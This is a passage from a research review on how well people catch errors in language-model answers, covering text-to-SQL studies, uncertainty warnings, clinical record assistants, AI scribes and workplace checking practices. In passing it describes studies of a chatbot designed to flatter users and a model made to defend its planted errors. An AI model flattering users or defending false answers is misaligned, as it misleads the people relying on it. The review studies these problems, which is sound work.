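People who can read SQL might catch errors that others miss. Ipeirotis and Zheng recruited 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL. They assigned ten to use SQL-LLM, which ran on GPT-4o in spring 2025, and ten to write their own queries in Snowflake. The tasks came from BIRD and included hints that named the right columns.

SQL-LLM reduced the time per query by 31%, but its users got 46% of their answers right, compared with 64% for people who wrote the SQL themselves. The accuracy gap could be chance (p = 0.08), and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 39-point loss to a 2-point gain. SQL-LLM timed out on 11 of one person's 12 tasks, and the gap narrows to 14 points without that session. People got about as many answers right per hour with SQL-LLM (4.6) as without it (4.2).

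These figures replace those in the first version of the paper, posted in November 2025. Ipeirotis and Zheng later dropped that version's accuracy results because they couldn't trace them to graded answers. When they graded every query again, the comparison gave the opposite result.

More than half of the wrong answers in both groups came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. One task asked how many authors were named Adam. Four of the ten SQL-LLM users submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted authors such as Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. All four could read SQL, and the search pattern was on the screen.

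The participants' own remarks did not reliably indicate whether they had succeeded. Eleven of them thought aloud clearly enough for analysis. With SQL-LLM, they got 57% of tasks right when they had said something positive and 38% when they hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Among those writing their own SQL, the figures were 65% and 67%. Many of these remarks concerned a single step, so they didn't always judge the final answer.

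Signs of confusion were more informative about whether users got a task right. SQL-LLM users got 31% of tasks right when they had sounded confused and 67% when they hadn't. For people writing SQL in Snowflake, the figures were 57% and 88%. This analysis included only four SQL-LLM users and seven Snowflake users, so the pattern needs a larger test.

The experiment can't show which part of SQL-LLM caused any of these differences. Its users had a box for plain-language questions, suggested tables, generated SQL they could edit, a button for a new attempt and a chat window, while the others had none of these. A low score could mean that GPT-4o wrote poor queries, or that people failed to check them or made good ones worse. The researchers can't tell which happened because the system didn't record the model's first query or the user's changes.

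Ipeirotis and Zheng propose planting known errors in queries. Researchers could show people the same faulty query with and without one feature, such as the visible SQL, to measure how much that feature helps them find the error. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, because people might find artificial errors more easily. In Venkat and Anjali's audit, a company's confidence score caught planted errors far more often than natural ones.

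### Staff who don't know SQL

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often staff who know the work but not SQL catch wrong queries. The closest is *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, from November 2026. Fourteen physicians, most of whom knew little SQL, queried a database of 100 intensive-care patients. They used GPT-5.4 in two forms, one that answered each question once and one that could hold a conversation.

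Ten of the 14 physicians trusted the conversational version's results more than the single-answer version's, and none trusted them less. The researchers later checked 186 of the conversational version's answers and found 72% correct. They didn't record whether the physicians had noticed that the other 52 were wrong. They also didn't check the single-answer version's replies to the physicians' own questions, so it's unclear whether the extra trust was justified.

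The study does show that real questions are much harder than benchmark ones. The conversational version asked for clarification on 25% of participants' own questions, but on only 2% of the prepared ones. The other experiments in this section used prepared questions, so their participants had a clearer idea of the right answer than a physician or planner often has.

About a third of the wrong answers came from queries that matched names incorrectly. For example, a search for epinephrine also found norepinephrine, a different drug. Other wrong answers counted admissions instead of patients. A physician would know both distinctions but would still have to notice that the query had missed them.

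Several physicians valued the conversation because they could check an answer by asking follow-up questions. However, the answer to a follow-up question may agree with the first answer because both contain the same error. In about a quarter of the wrong answers, the model had carried over a mistake from earlier in the conversation, such as a wrong definition of the patient group.

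## Whether people act on signals of doubt

People who can't find the error in a query might still reject its answer if the system warned them. A useful warning makes them accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject many more right ones or spend much longer on each answer. In several experiments, warnings led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but people still accepted many, and they usually also rejected more right answers, took longer, or both.

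### The newest experiments

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links and search the web before deciding. One group saw plain answers, and the other three saw the model's uncertainty in different forms:

- A red bar gave one percentage for the whole answer.
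- A diagram split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- Red shading marked the doubtful words, with a darker red for greater doubt.

None of the three displays (shaded words, a bar and a diagram) reliably improved accuracy, and the time taken didn't differ. The shaded words made participants agree with the model more often. Since half of the model's answers were wrong and accuracy didn't improve, participants probably accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Perhaps shading a few words made the rest of the text look certain, but the experiment didn't test this. The bar and the diagram didn't raise agreement, but they made participants less confident in their own answers.

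The diagram also led people to search the web and open links less often. Some SQLucid users asked for a confidence score beside each step, and this result is a reason for caution about adding one, although the steps here were medical arguments rather than parts of a query.

The problem may have been the scores. The bar and the diagram used the model's own stated confidence, the weakest kind of score in the published tests. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept overconfident scores because real systems show them. Their results are therefore a fair guide to current practice, but not to how people would treat a score that usually identified wrong answers.

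A smaller study had better results with warnings that gave a reason. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to check two long texts written by a small model, as if preparing them for a teammate. Participants could check only five statements in each. For one text, the screen labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. For the other, U-Lens listed the doubtful passages in order of priority, each with a card that explained what might be wrong, such as a confused location, and suggested how to check it.

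With U-Lens, participants finished in 22.3 minutes instead of 28.8. They used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on correct statements, compared with 1.75 when they had only the labels. They judged 72.5% of the checked statements correctly, compared with 62.5%, but this difference was not significant.

The reasons thus helped people choose what to check, but may not have helped them judge what they checked. Both versions used the same program to score the doubtful passages, so better scoring can't explain the whole difference. But U-Lens combined the reasons with a ranked list and suggested actions, and it's unclear from the study which of these mattered.

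### Earlier experiments

The earliest of the main experiments, reported in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), also had the most encouraging result. In it, 120 people used a search tool built on GPT-3 to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. The first two tasks were routine. In the third, the tool's first answer was usually wrong because it gave one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down.

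Without any marking, only 26% of people chose the right car in the third task. When the tool marked doubtful numbers in red, 53% did, and when it also marked the more certain numbers in green, 58% did. Accuracy on the routine tasks stayed about the same, so the marks didn't noticeably lead people to abandon right answers.

The gain came from second queries, which took extra time. Among people who put the whole question into one query and saw coloured marks, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did when it was wrong. Without marks, 2 of 19 followed up in either case.

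In the third task, the researchers arranged for later queries to return accurate figures, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer. These conditions were unusually favourable. A planner who asks the pump question again, by contrast, will probably get another query that reads the blank site column.

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges, or phrases that express doubt. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictitious search engine that was wrong half the time. For one group, half of the search engine's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

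| Group and answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges on any answer | 67.0% | 11.5% | 2.13 min |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 56.4% | 7.8% | 2.00 min |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 48.0% | 10.8% | 2.19 min |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 67.2% | 5.2% | 1.84 min |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 52.0% | 16.9% | 2.23 min |

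Within each group, a hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than it increased rejection of right ones. The split between right and wrong answers was exploratory, so the exact figures are uncertain. In the planned analysis, overall accuracy was significantly higher with first-person hedges (72.8%) than with none (63.9%). The extra time was significant only for impersonal hedges.

The program hedged at random, so its hedges didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. They helped because they led people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet on 34% of the questions with hedged answers and 23% of the others. But people who never saw the program were slightly more accurate still, at 74.2%, and took less time.

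Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three kinds of warning in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from a law-school admission test, saw right or wrong advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw a fixed disclaimer asking them to verify the information. Others saw uncertain words shaded red or pink, or read an argument that left out the final answer. These are the results for cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

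| Form of the advice | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words marked | 38% | 48% |
| Without the final answer | 37% | 42% |

Marking words and leaving out the answer each significantly reduced the acceptance of wrong advice. Both also seem to have made people reject more right advice, although these increases weren't significant. Participants took significantly longer with both. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between the two kinds of mistake, and it added little time.

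The disclaimer's advantage didn't carry over to a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, where none of the warnings significantly improved the balance. When participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, the share of cases in which they moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%. On the logic questions, people gained more confidence after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

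The warnings in this experiment did change behaviour, but they mostly failed to improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. The experiment is therefore questionable evidence for the claim, made in the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) supports that claim better. Its participants discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. Labels that disclosed the flattery made the chatbot seem less objective but had little effect on how far people followed its advice.

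### When most warnings are false alarms

In the experiments by Villavicencio, Kim and Bo, about half of the answers were wrong. Errors are much rarer in a good database assistant, which makes any warning less reliable. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 80 are wrong, and warns about 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones:

warnings on wrong answers = 0.60 × 80 = 48

warnings on right answers = 0.15 × 920 = 138

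share of warnings that are justified = 48 / (48 + 138) ≈ 26%

A wrong answer is four times as likely as a right one to carry a warning, yet about three in four warnings are false alarms, because there are so many more right answers. The share changes with the false-alarm rate and with the number of errors:

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Right answers that get a warning | Justified warnings | False alarms | Share justified |
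|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5% | 48 | 46 | 51% |
| 80 | 15% | 48 | 138 | 26% |
| 80 | 30% | 48 | 276 | 15% |
| 20 | 15% | 12 | 147 | 8% |
| 500 | 15% | 300 | 75 | 80% |

The third row uses rates close to those of Google's combined round-trip and synthetic checks. The fourth shows what happens when the model improves but the warning system doesn't. The last row has the error rate of a typical experiment, where participants would find four in five such warnings justified.

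Warnings that are right 26% of the time still have some value, since only 8% of answers chosen at random contain an error. But a planner who checks every warning will find no error about three times out of four, and may start to ignore warnings. If planners ignore half of them, they will find 24 of the 80 errors instead of 48.

Hospital staff and pilots know this problem as alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are often unfounded. Bo and colleagues expect it to make their disclaimer less effective over time, and suggest that disclaimers may work best for new users. Their participants answered only four questions, and those in the two medical experiments answered eight, which is too few to show how people respond after many warnings.

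Hedges that models add unprompted would do even worse. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. In that test 64.0% of the hedged answers were wrong, but only because the models got over 40% of all answers wrong. At the same rates, if 80 of 1,000 answers were wrong, models would hedge about 20 of the wrong answers and 102 of the right ones. Only about one hedge in six would then mark an error, and the other 60 errors would carry no hedge.

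### Four ways to express the same doubt

A system could express its doubt about the pump count in at least four ways:

| Format | What the planner might see | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Confidence: 80%" | Tested on medical answers, with no reliable gain in accuracy |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but it seems that three pumps had a seal failure." | Tested on medical answers, with fewer wrong answers accepted |
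| Mark on the doubtful part | The words "at the North site" in red | Tested on car data, logic and medical answers, with mixed results |
| Stated reason | "Two readings of 'site' gave different totals: 3 by work order, 5 by asset register." | Tested only on general prose, combined with a ranked list and suggested checks |

In the last row, the register gives 5 instead of the correct 4 because the query still counts P-11 twice. None of these experiments compared all four formats on the same answers, so the table isn't a ranking. The percentage is the simplest to add, but it doesn't show the planner what to check.

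Small changes in the wording of a hedge have large effects on whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people chose to rely on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm quite sure it's". If a model generates its own hedges, people's reliance could therefore change even when the model's confidence does not.

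The effect also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and the opening words of an answer, half the time in English, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on confident openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged openings more in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedges are common in everyday Japanese.

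Since people never saw the answers, the experiment measured how the wording affected their reliance but not whether they caught errors. Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk of relying on a wrong answer by multiplying reliance on confident wording by the share of GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong. This gave 7.5% in English (0.663 × 0.113) and 11.7% in Japanese. For a company with plants in several countries, a translated hedge may not work equally well.

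Marking doubtful parts of an answer seems to work best when a person can check what is marked. Spatharioti's tool marked only numbers. The other two experiments marked any word with a low token probability, which can reflect doubt about phrasing as well as facts. For a database answer, the system would have to base its marks on the query. The model copies the 3 from the query's result, so it would probably assign that number a high probability even when the query is wrong.

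The stated reason looks most useful for an operator because it shows what needs to be settled. But in the experiment by Warren and colleagues, an explanation of the system's certainty didn't significantly reduce the use of wrong verdicts. No published experiment appears to have tested a message about two readings of a database term, so for now this format is only a recommendation. The system can give this reason only if it has tried both readings, but all five runs of the pump question took the site from the work orders.

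Models seldom volunteer reasons to doubt their answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models attempted 471 answers to questions that lacked necessary context, and first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context in only 27 of them (5.7%). When models do object, they may do so too gently. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) had people rate a statement's accuracy before and after reading a model's response to it. Most indirect objections, and most objections mixed with agreement, did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate. A reason for doubt should therefore be stated directly and separately from the rest of the answer.

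### How people treat answers without a warning

If some answers carry warnings, people may assume the others have been checked. Misinformation researchers call this the implied truth effect. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labels on AI-generated images made people more likely to believe misleading claims that came with unlabelled, human-made images. An earlier study by Altay and Gilardi found no such effect from labels on headlines.

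In the hedging experiment, people who saw hedges on some of a language model's answers did not accept noticeably more of the unhedged wrong answers than people who saw no hedges. The acceptance rate was 67.2% with impersonal hedges, 56.4% with first-person hedges and 67.0% with no hedges. This is only a rough test of whether hedging some answers makes the others more credible. The comparison was not planned, and the hedges were random, so participants had no chance to learn that unhedged answers were safer. One participant still wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

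Rathi and colleagues note that people rely more on statements without any expression of confidence than on openly confident ones. A warning can also draw attention away from the rest of the text. Six of the 18 people who used U-Lens worried that its suggestions fragmented their reading, and one admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully.

Some extra trust in unmarked answers is reasonable if the warnings are informative. In the example above, 32 of the 814 answers without warnings are wrong, or 3.9%, compared with 8% of all answers. But people may stop checking unmarked answers altogether. Suppose operators without warnings caught a quarter of all errors and missed 60 of the 80. If they now check only the answers with warnings, they miss 32 errors when they act on every warning, but 64 when they act on a third of them, which is more than they missed without warnings.

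The errors most likely to go unmarked are those the model repeats in every run, as it could with the count of chemical sites. *SpanUQ* (2026) therefore advises designers to avoid suggesting that the system has verified unmarked text. An interface could instead state what it checked and what it did not, for example "Five runs agreed; blank sites not checked", but no one has tested whether operators would read such a line.

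## How much people check at work and what it costs

Participants in most of these experiments did little except judge answers. A nurse or planner at work asks a question in the middle of other tasks, often in a hurry, and usually gets a right answer. People in that position may stop checking, but if they check everything, they may lose the time the assistant was supposed to save.

### A trial on hospital records

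The best evidence that staff can check answers and still save time comes from Duke University's health system. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout, an assistant that answers questions from a patient's record and links each claim to its source. Scout keeps the identifier of every note, lab result and uploaded document it reads and passes it through to the answer. For a claim from a note, the reader can open an evidence card showing the passage Scout used.

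Twenty physicians, nurses and other staff from seven specialties each worked through ten patient charts, five with Scout and five with the ordinary record system alone, in random order. The tasks resembled their normal work. For example, they had to prepare for a meeting about a cancer patient by listing the tumour's type and stage and every earlier treatment. They timed themselves, stopping when they would have been comfortable passing the work on. For the Scout cases, they were instructed to verify their work, either in Scout or in the record system.

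The average time fell from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, or by 37.6%. This includes writing the request, waiting for Scout and whatever checking people did. Senior physicians then scored the finished work from 0 to 10 without knowing which cases had used Scout:

| Quality | Scout minus record system | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to +0.61 |
| Completeness | +0.84 | +0.44 to +1.24 |
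| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to +0.43 |

Gao and colleagues decided in advance to count Scout as no worse if the whole interval lay above −0.5, and it did on all three measures. Half a point is a sensible margin for typical quality, since a whole point separates work with no clinically significant errors from work with one of moderate importance. But an average can hide a rare, serious error. If accuracy fell by five points in one of 25 cases and stayed the same in the rest, the average would fall by 0.2, which is still inside the interval.

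Rare errors can also cancel out the time saved. Scout saved about 3.6 minutes per task, or three hours over 50 tasks. If it led to one extra error in those 50 tasks, and that error took three hours to fix, there would be no net saving. With only 100 tasks on each side, the trial could easily have missed an increase in errors that small.

### Whether the citations caught any errors

The trial shows that Scout as a whole saved time without a noticeable loss of quality. It doesn't show that the citations helped anyone catch an error, because every Scout user had them and nobody planted errors for the users to find. The reviewers also scored only the finished work, so if Scout's drafts were already good, people could have copied them without reading them and scored just as well.

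The drafts seem to have been good. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check Scout's answers to all 70 tasks against the charts, and it flagged 51 errors. They then checked by hand the 187 claims in the answers for five patients. GPT-4.1 had flagged 17 of these claims, but the charts supported 11 of them. Two more were true but lacked a proper citation. The other four, about 2% of the 187, were wrong, mostly because they repeated outdated findings or put symptoms in the wrong list.

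Five patients are too few for a reliable error rate, and checking the claims in an answer can't reveal what the answer left out. The result still casts doubt on other automated counts. GPT-4.1 used prompts from the ChatEHR study, so the automated error count for ChatEHR's summaries may also include many false alarms.

In a pilot that ran alongside the trial from late September to the end of December 2025, 213 staff sent Scout 6,641 queries, more than half of them for broad summaries of a patient's history. About 70 people were using it each week by the end. Duke logs every interaction with Scout, but Gao and colleagues don't report how often staff opened an evidence card, which would have been the most direct evidence of how much they checked.

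Staff rated their own performance 4.8 points worse on a 100-point scale when they used Scout, although the reviewers found the work no worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who search a chart themselves get to know it, while those who review a draft feel less certain. Some of that doubt is useful if it leads people to check the evidence.

The results from two studies of similar tools also don't measure how many wrong statements the source links helped people find. In the pilot for *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians who relied on summaries linked to the source documents often reviewed charts faster, with no loss of accuracy. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* reports that clinicians found it easy to inspect the source of each sentence.

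### How much staff check without a trial

Outside trials, most of the evidence is self-reported. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital between January and March 2026. Fifty-six of them used AI at least weekly for clinical documents, mainly ChatGPT for discharge summaries and referral letters. These users reported checking an average of 70.3% of its outputs line by line, and 64% said they had found an error that could have affected a patient's care.

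The true figure is probably lower, since few clinicians like to admit skipping checks. But some may read the risky documents closely and skim the rest, which would be a good use of their time. The survey can't distinguish this from carelessness. Respondents who had more trust in the output checked less of it, though the correlation was modest (−0.31).

Checking an answer isn't the same as finding its error, so two shares have to be multiplied:

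errors caught = share of answers checked × share of errors noticed during a check

In the experiment with articles about threatened animals, people shown the relevant passages noticed about 81% of the errors. If the Romanian staff did as well on the 70.3% of documents they checked, they would catch 57% of all errors. They would catch more if they chose to check the documents more likely to contain errors, and fewer if they were tired or rushed.

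Usage logs record behaviour instead of opinions, but clicks are hard to interpret. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analysed logs from Asta, a set of AI tools for finding and summarising papers. Users were slightly more likely to click on a citation when another model had rated the report as good. If they were mainly investigating suspicious claims, they would be expected to click more in poor reports, so they were probably following up papers that interested them. A hospital or plant that counts how often people open sources should therefore also record what they do next, such as whether they correct the answer.

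Editing records have a similar weakness. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians rated 494 notes drafted by an ambient scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and writes it up, and reported that 21.1% needed no editing. Those notes may have been right, or the clinicians may not have read them closely.

### What careless use looks like

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a laboratory study of how people behave when they miss errors. The researchers recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who worked with a model that gave them false information. Participants had 15 minutes for each task. In one, they summarised a scientific article, and the model's version contained 11 planted errors. In another, they planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 20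 planted errors about details such as ticket prices. The model defended its errors when participants questioned them.

People who kept more of the model's errors tended to copy whole paragraphs, five or six times a minute, and paste them unchanged. Those who kept fewer errors copied less and edited what they pasted. They had also spent time reading the task before turning to the model, and several said they had already formed an idea of the answer. Some of the people who relied most on the model paused and asked it a follow-up question, but then accepted its false answer.

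These patterns are correlations, and many come from small groups. The pattern of hesitating and then giving in, for example, came from nine people. Reading the task first may prevent errors, or careful people may simply be more likely to read it first and to make fewer errors. The patterns could still help designers decide when an interface should interrupt. If a planner copies the pump count into a report within two seconds of seeing it, the screen could show the three work orders then, instead of interrupting the planner on every question.

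### Two reviews of the same notes

A study by Bergman and colleagues seems to show that clinicians miss most errors in AI-written notes. Their preprint, posted in August 2026, covers 385 simulated consultations in five countries. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2%. Bergman and colleagues all work for the company whose scribe they evaluated.

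The automated reviewer may have raised false alarms, as GPT-4.1 did at Duke, or counted slips that the clinicians saw and thought too trivial to mention, so the gap between 6.2% and 24.4% does not show that the clinicians missed three quarters of the errors. Fox and colleagues measured how much the standard for confirming an error matters by giving one model the same 1,295 suspected errors twice. The model confirmed 9.3% when told to reject any suspicion it could defensibly reject and 79.0% when given a lenient instruction, a much larger gap than the one between the clinicians and the automated reviewer.

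Their own audit of three commercial scribes suggests that clinicians have many errors to find. Under a strict standard, 31.3% of 565 notes contained at least one. The errors included invented names and physical examinations that couldn't have taken place because the consultation was by telephone. The products worked without a patient record, and having one might have prevented some of the errors.

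The audit also shows how long a careful check takes. An independent clinician, who had the note, the transcript and a description of each suspected error, took 44 minutes to judge 16 of them, with a median of two minutes. Errors that a quoted passage could settle took less than 90 seconds. The longest item took nearly 14 minutes because it concerned a diagnosis missing from the note, and the clinician had to read the whole transcript. Rows missing from a database answer are slow to check for the same reason.

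Few clinicians have time to check every summary against the full patient record. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took more than seven minutes on average to read a simulated record, and a standard appointment with a general practitioner in England lasts ten. If they had to check the full record during the appointment, they would have less than three minutes left for the patient.

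### Why people check less when errors are rare

In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, complacency means failing to monitor a machine closely enough because it usually works. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they missed few. Complacency therefore depends on what else a person has to do, so a nurse caring for six patients may be prone to it.

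People are also more likely to miss faults that are rare, even when they are trying to find them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. After many images without a tool, they gave up searching too soon.

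Some of the decline in checking is a reasonable response to what checks achieve. If a check takes five minutes and reveals 80% of errors, the time needed to find one error is:

5 minutes / (error rate × 0.8)

| Wrong answers | Checks for each error found | Time for each error found |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 12.5 minutes |
| 5% | 25 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| 1% | 125 | 10 hours 25 minutes |

The first row resembles a typical experiment. In the last row, a planner who checks everything spends more than a working day to find one error, and until then sees no sign that checking is worthwhile. It probably isn't worthwhile for a count of spare gaskets and clearly is for a drug allergy, but a clinician checking allergies would see just as little sign of that in daily work. The 80% figure is also too high at low error rates if attention falls as it did in the search experiment.

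An organisation therefore has to decide which answers are worth the effort of checking, rather than leave the amount of checking to habit. It then has to find a way to keep people attentive to those answers.

### Answering before seeing the answer

One remedy is to ask the operator for an answer before showing the model's. An operator who has already answered "four pumps" will notice if the model's answer is three. This is an example of cognitive forcing, a group of designs that make people think when they would otherwise accept the machine's output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Liu and colleagues add that cognitive forcing can make people reject good advice.

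Asking people to guess first suits clinical judgement better than database questions. A physician can usually suggest a diagnosis, but a planner who asks how many pumps failed doesn't know the answer. Making the planner guess every time would use up most of the time saved.

A lighter version would ask the planner to name one thing that should be in the answer, such as a pump they remember. If the planner typed "P-22", the system could run a why-not query on it and show the work order with the blank site. This would take only a few seconds, but it would need testing, and it wouldn't help a planner who couldn't remember anything to name.

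### Required checks

An interface can withhold an answer until the operator has opened its sources, but an operator in a hurry can open them without reading them. Even people who read them may be fooled. This happened to many of the physicians who had to rate CORA's citations before continuing.

A required check is more likely to help if the operator has to notice the likely fault to complete it. For the pump count, the screen could list the three work orders and include a field for the number of different pumps they cover. The planner would have to see that P-11 appears twice. A button labelled "I have verified this answer" requires only a click, and its main effect may be to make the planner responsible for the error.

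Required checks also delay every correct answer. If a check takes one minute and 2% of answers are wrong, a department with 1,000 questions a month spends nearly 17 hours on checks for a chance to catch 20 errors. That would be reasonable for orders that shut down a production line, but for everything else, staff would soon learn to click through the checks without doing them.

Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend that hospitals specify what staff must verify and monitor whether they do it. In their survey, only about one in five respondents knew of any hospital guidance on using AI. A short list of answers that always need a check, such as allergies and doses, would take less work than a rule for every document and be easier to enforce.

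### Planted errors and second reviews

Threats are rare in airport baggage, so software adds the image of a gun or knife to the X-rays of some ordinary bags and notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test. Screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would, and their managers learn how many they catch.

A database assistant could do the same. If 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the system adds 40 planted errors, an operator sees 50 errors in 1,040 answers, or almost 5% instead of 1%. The planted errors also make it possible to measure the operator's detection rate, which can't be done from ordinary logs. An operator who catches 30 of the 40 has a detection rate of 75%, with a margin of error from about 60% to 86%.

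Planting false answers to test staff is riskier than planting fictional guns in baggage scans. A screener who misses a fictional gun lets an ordinary suitcase through, but a planner who misses a false stock count may order the wrong parts. The system would have to reveal the test as soon as the planner accepted the answer, before anyone could act on it or copy it elsewhere. In a clinic, even that delay may be unacceptable, so practice cases would be safer than live ones. Staff who often see false answers may also start to reject true ones.

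The planted errors have to resemble real ones, as in an experiment. The best examples would come from the organisation's own past mistakes, such as a repeated work order or a filter that dropped blank sites.

In second review, a colleague takes a random sample of answers that operators have already accepted and works them out again from the records, so no false answers need to be planted. The check comes too late to protect the operator, but it shows which errors get through, so whoever owns the definitions can correct the cause. The sample should include answers that carried no warning, since nobody else will question those.

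A small sample can make answers look more accurate than they are. If a reviewer finds no errors in 100 answers, the true error rate could still be about 3%. At five minutes each, those 100 reviews would take more than eight hours. Reviewers also need a written standard for what counts as an error. Without one, the measured error rate may rise from one month to the next only because a stricter reviewer took over.

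A verifier can reduce the work of checking by choosing which claims people review. In the hand-checked Scout answers, all 170 claims that GPT-4.1 had passed were correct, so a person could have found every incorrect claim by reading the 17 it had flagged. This result is promising, but the sample is very small. People would still have to check a separate random sample for omissions and for errors that the verifier passes.

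### Training

There is weak evidence that training stops people from relying on a model's wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested physicians who had all completed a course in AI literacy. Those who received some flawed advice from a language model diagnosed less accurately than those who received advice without errors. The study had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm, but it didn't prevent it.

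General knowledge about AI may be the wrong thing to teach, because most people already know that models make mistakes. In the Romanian survey, 73% of regular users and 77% of other staff worried about factual errors, yet the regular users left nearly a third of their documents without a full check.

Encountering a specific error may do more to increase checking. Users who had encountered a clinically relevant error said they checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% among those who hadn't. But they may have found errors because they already checked more. A trial could test this by showing some operators real mistakes from their own database, with the records that revealed them, and then counting how many new errors they catch over the following months.
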